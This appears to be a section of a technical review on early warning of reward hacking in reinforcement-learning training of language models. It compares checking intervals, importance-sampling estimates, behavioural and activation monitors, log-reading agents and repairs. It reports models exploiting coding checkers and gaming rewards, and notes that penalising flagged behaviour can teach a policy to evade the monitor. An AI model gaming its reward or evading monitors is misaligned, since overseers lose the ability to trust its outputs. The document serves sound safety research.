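In the growth model with $k = 0.05$, a shortcut takes 88 steps to spread from 10% of outputs to 90%. It reaches half of outputs after 44 steps, which is the onset by Deng and colleagues' definition. The next table assumes that the takeover begins at a random moment between checks and that each check measures the shortcut's share exactly.

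| Steps between checks | Checks during the 88 steps | Alarm at 10%: chance it comes before the onset | Alarm at 10%: highest share when it sounds | Alarm at 1%: chance it comes before the onset | Alarm at 1%: highest share when it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 or 4 | 100% | 28% | 100% | 3% |
| 50 | 1 or 2 | 88% | 58% | 100% | 11% |
| 100 | 0 or 1 | 44% | 94% | 92% | 60% |

If the developer checked every 100 steps and set an alarm at 10%, they would usually learn of the takeover after its onset. In the worst case, 94% of outputs would already contain the shortcut.

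Lowering the alarm threshold to 1% helps about as much as checking twice as often, but it requires a larger sample. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a check needs about 300 outputs when the share is 1%, compared with about 30 when it is 10%.

Some takeovers are faster. In the medical run where Wang and colleagues planted certain words, the log-odds rose by about 0.10 per step once the words began to spread. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 44 steps, so a developer would have to halve every interval in the table to get the same protection.

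### Estimating rates too low to observe

Ordinary sampling can't measure a hack that occurs once in a million outputs. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates with *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimated rate for that increase. The method assumes that an exploit usually appears in a reasoning model's chain of thought before it appears in the answer.

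1. The team fine-tuned a copy of the model to write exploits without any reasoning. It then let this donor model reason before answering, and collected the openings of its reasoning.
2. The original model continued from those openings, and the team counted how often it produced a working exploit.
3. Each exploit counted in proportion to how likely the original model was to write that opening, compared with the donor.

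If every opening is 10,000 times as likely under the donor as under the original model, and 20% of the continuations are exploits, the estimated exploit rate is 0.2 divided by 10,000, or 0.002%.

EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B as it learned to hack coding problems. The training was supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, not reinforcement learning. To check the estimates, the team measured the true rate by sampling many ordinary outputs.

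| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The estimates are roughly 60 to 100,000 times too low at the first three checkpoints, and two later estimates are above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The estimates are also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose.

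The errors come partly from how the model first learned to hack. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the observed exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seems to have found them by accident. By checkpoint 44, the share had dropped to 16.7%. The estimates use openings about exploiting the checker, which can't represent accidental hacks, so they miss most of the early cases.

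The trend in the estimates was a more useful warning than their level. The team fitted a slope to the first two or three estimates for each type of exploit and used it to predict whether the model would eventually hack more than 10% of the time. The AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.90 with the earlier cut-off and 1.00 with the later one. When Claude wrote the openings after seeing an example of the exploit, the AUC was only 0.27 and 0.52.

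The perfect score is based on only 16 cases, six of which crossed the 10% line. Of the other ten, eight came from control models that had never trained on exploits and two came from the exploit-trained model, so the task was mostly to tell an exploit-trained model from one trained on something else. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning. Like SimHack's forecasts, it also requires the developer to know the exploit in advance.

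### Watching how an agent works

When an agent searches the web or acts in a simulated world, its recorded behavior may change before its reward does. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to train a search agent with a separately normalized reward for each aspect of its behavior. The number of turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests setting an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number of turns.

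The 15-step figure is a rough guide at best. Verma gives one number for all four runs, without separate lead times or a count of false alarms in healthy runs. The book also lists one of the four as crashed or unstable and two as having learned nothing, so there are few clear collapses for which a lead time could be measured.

An alarm for high tool-call counts would also miss agents that stop searching too soon. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a search agent trained with ordinary GRPO made far fewer tool calls as its reward rose, and it didn't consistently find more of the evidence it needed. Adding a reward for finding evidence made the decline more gradual. Fewer calls can also mean that an agent has become more efficient, so a developer should check whether enough evidence still supports its answers.

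Another of Verma's runs shows why it is useful to set an alarm for low search counts. Its reward gave points for both correct answers and good search habits. At step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and the agent was making about one search per question. The agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, so an alarm for either the low search count or the drop in accuracy would have given about 300 steps of warning.

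The best test of a warning signal during reinforcement learning combines several measurements. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and gave them a small bonus for predicting their next observation. The agents eventually learned to make their surroundings predictable by repeating themselves. Prediction accuracy rose to 100% and task success fell to zero.

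The failure depended on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. When every attempt in a group fails, the scores differ only by the bonus and a minor penalty for invalid actions. The division then gives predictability about as much weight in training as task success would normally have.

Wang's alarm sounds once a run has shown all of these signs:

- Policy entropy has declined.
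- Prediction accuracy has reached 95%.
- The average episode has reached 95% of the maximum length, because the agent no longer finishes its tasks.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. The rule flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and gave a false alarm in one of the 11 runs that didn't collapse. With so few runs, the actual detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 36%. The rule was never tested on five later collapses.

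Entropy alone would have been a poor warning signal. It dropped to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding and to 0.04 in another just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. The rule also detects only one kind of failure. Two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed after using the same predictions as a supervised training task rather than as a reward. Their episodes didn't reach the maximum length, so the rule can't detect this kind of collapse.

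Ordinary signs of good behavior were misleading. In one test, a collapsed agent took invalid actions only 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a healthy agent of the same size. But the collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy one. Counting repeated actions requires no judge and no knowledge of the particular exploit, although some tasks require repetition.

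### Reading internal activations

A model's activations might reveal a shortcut before its outputs do. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart. The monitor scores a response by averaging the classifier's output over tokens and layers.

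They then tested the monitor on versions it hadn't seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common hacking was, because a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.86 if 75% of them were hacks.

The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. A monitor that read only the first part of each response could therefore miss much of the signal in Qwen.

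This kind of monitor might let a developer stop a bad response partway through, but that is different from warning many training steps ahead that hacks will become common. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data, so a developer could run it on the same prompts at every checkpoint and look for an increase. Wilhelm and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether the score would rise before hacks became common in a reinforcement-learning run.

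The classifier may also become less accurate as training changes the model. De Negri and colleagues note that fine-tuning can alter what a probe reads and even hide a harmful state from it. To check for this, a developer could test the classifier on known examples of hacking at each checkpoint.

### Searching the training logs

A language model can also look for shortcuts that nobody has specified. Wang and colleagues gave a log-reading agent the prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores from the six CHERRL takeovers, but did not tell it which feature earned the bonus. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, then measured how often a suspected feature appeared and narrowed down the step at which the feature began to spread.

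The researchers gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several language models. The step-by-step monitors read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step.

| Detector | Average distance from the onset (steps) | Largest distance (steps) | Takeovers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 82 | 0 |
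| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 84 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 104 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 45 | 136 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 46 | 180 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70 | 302 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 72 | 146 | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor with proxy scores | 100 | 188 | 3 |

The step-by-step monitors may have missed half of the takeovers because they had no definition of the planted feature. In a separate check, five of the researchers were given a definition and rated single outputs without knowing which training step each came from. Any two of them gave the same rating (absent, weak or dominant) 85% of the time. The features were easy to see in a single output once a reader knew what they were. Comparing early and late outputs is one way to identify them.

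The specialized agent's advantage over Claude Code is less certain. When both used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, the specialized agent's estimates were closer to the onset on average over six runs, but only because Claude Code dated one onset to step 220 instead of 116. Averaged over the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer.

These runs had already finished, so an early onset estimate isn't a warning. Claude Code with Haiku placed one onset at step 158, but the reference onset was step 460. Scoring by lead time alone would count this mistake as a warning 302 steps in advance. Every run in the comparison contained a takeover, so it also can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

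A fairer test of early warning would give the agent only the logs up to a certain step, repeat this at later steps, and record when it first raises an alarm. The agent would probably do worse, since it would have few or no late outputs full of the shortcut to compare with the early ones. The test would also need to include healthy runs.

### Slower recovery before a transition

Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate look for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. One of these is *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple model of a measurement's distance from its normal level, $x$, shows why:

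$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\phi$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. With $\phi = 0.5$, half of a disturbance disappears in one step and the readings' variance is $1.3\sigma^2$. With $\phi = 0.9$, the same recovery takes nearly seven steps and the variance is $5.3\sigma^2$. As $\phi$ approaches 1, each reading becomes more like the one before and the fluctuations grow.

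*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applied this idea to the rate of hacking at each level of problem difficulty. The method removes the trend from the rate, estimates $\phi$ over a moving window and raises an alarm when $\phi$ exceeds 0.7. Chauhan reports no false alarms and average lead times of 700 to 2,800 steps.

These results rest on very little evidence. The reported onsets and recall figures imply eight transitions, of which the method caught six. It caught only one of the three transitions when the reward depended on the final answer alone, the setting where hacking was worst. The onsets fall between steps 1,100 and 8,000, but the real training that Chauhan describes for this study lasted 50 steps with one random seed, so it is unclear what kind of runs produced the warnings.

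The theory may also not fit most shortcuts, because it describes a stable state that gradually loses its stability. In the growth model, a shortcut with a positive $k$ grows from the first step, so there is no stable state to begin with. Critical slowing down would be more plausible if $k$ started below zero and slowly rose past it, for example as the policy ran out of legitimate ways to improve.

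The method also has a practical limit because it requires a measured hacking rate, and a developer who has that measurement can watch directly for an increase.

### Acting before the takeover is complete

A person may not see an alarm until dozens of steps later, so the training software should save a checkpoint and pause the run automatically. Verma also suggests lowering the learning rate, which gives the developer more steps to respond but doesn't remove the cause of the change.

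The checkpoint saved when the alarm goes off already contains the shortcut. In the growth model with $k = 0.05$, a policy that uses the shortcut in 10% of outputs was using it in about 0.9% of them 50 steps earlier. If the developer restarts from that earlier point with the same reward, the shortcut will be back at 10% after about 50 steps. Frequent checkpoints make it easier to choose a good restart point, but the developer still has to fix the reward, as with a gradual decline.

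Waiting can make recovery impossible without a rollback. One of Wang's collapsed agents didn't recover after another 120 steps of training. Another stayed at zero success for 50 steps after Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, although removing it from the start had prevented the collapse. Phasing out the prediction bonus worked only if it was complete before success began to decline.

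The repair also has to address the cause. Cutting the weight of Wang's bonus to a tenth didn't prevent the collapse, because dividing by the standard deviation canceled the change. Verma first blamed the collapse at step 1,302 on answers that were too long for the limit, but doubling the limit only postponed the collapse to step 1,416.

Verma's eventual repair was to make the points for good search habits depend on correctness. The new reward multiplies them by

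$$g(f) = \frac{f}{1+e^{-f}}$$

where $f$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for looking well researched. An answer with an overlap of 0.5 gets 31% of those points and a perfect answer gets 73%. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The repair works only if the agent sometimes gives a partly correct answer, since otherwise the multiplier is always zero.

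A developer might also penalize whatever a monitor flags, but the policy can then learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behavior, which makes the monitor less informative.
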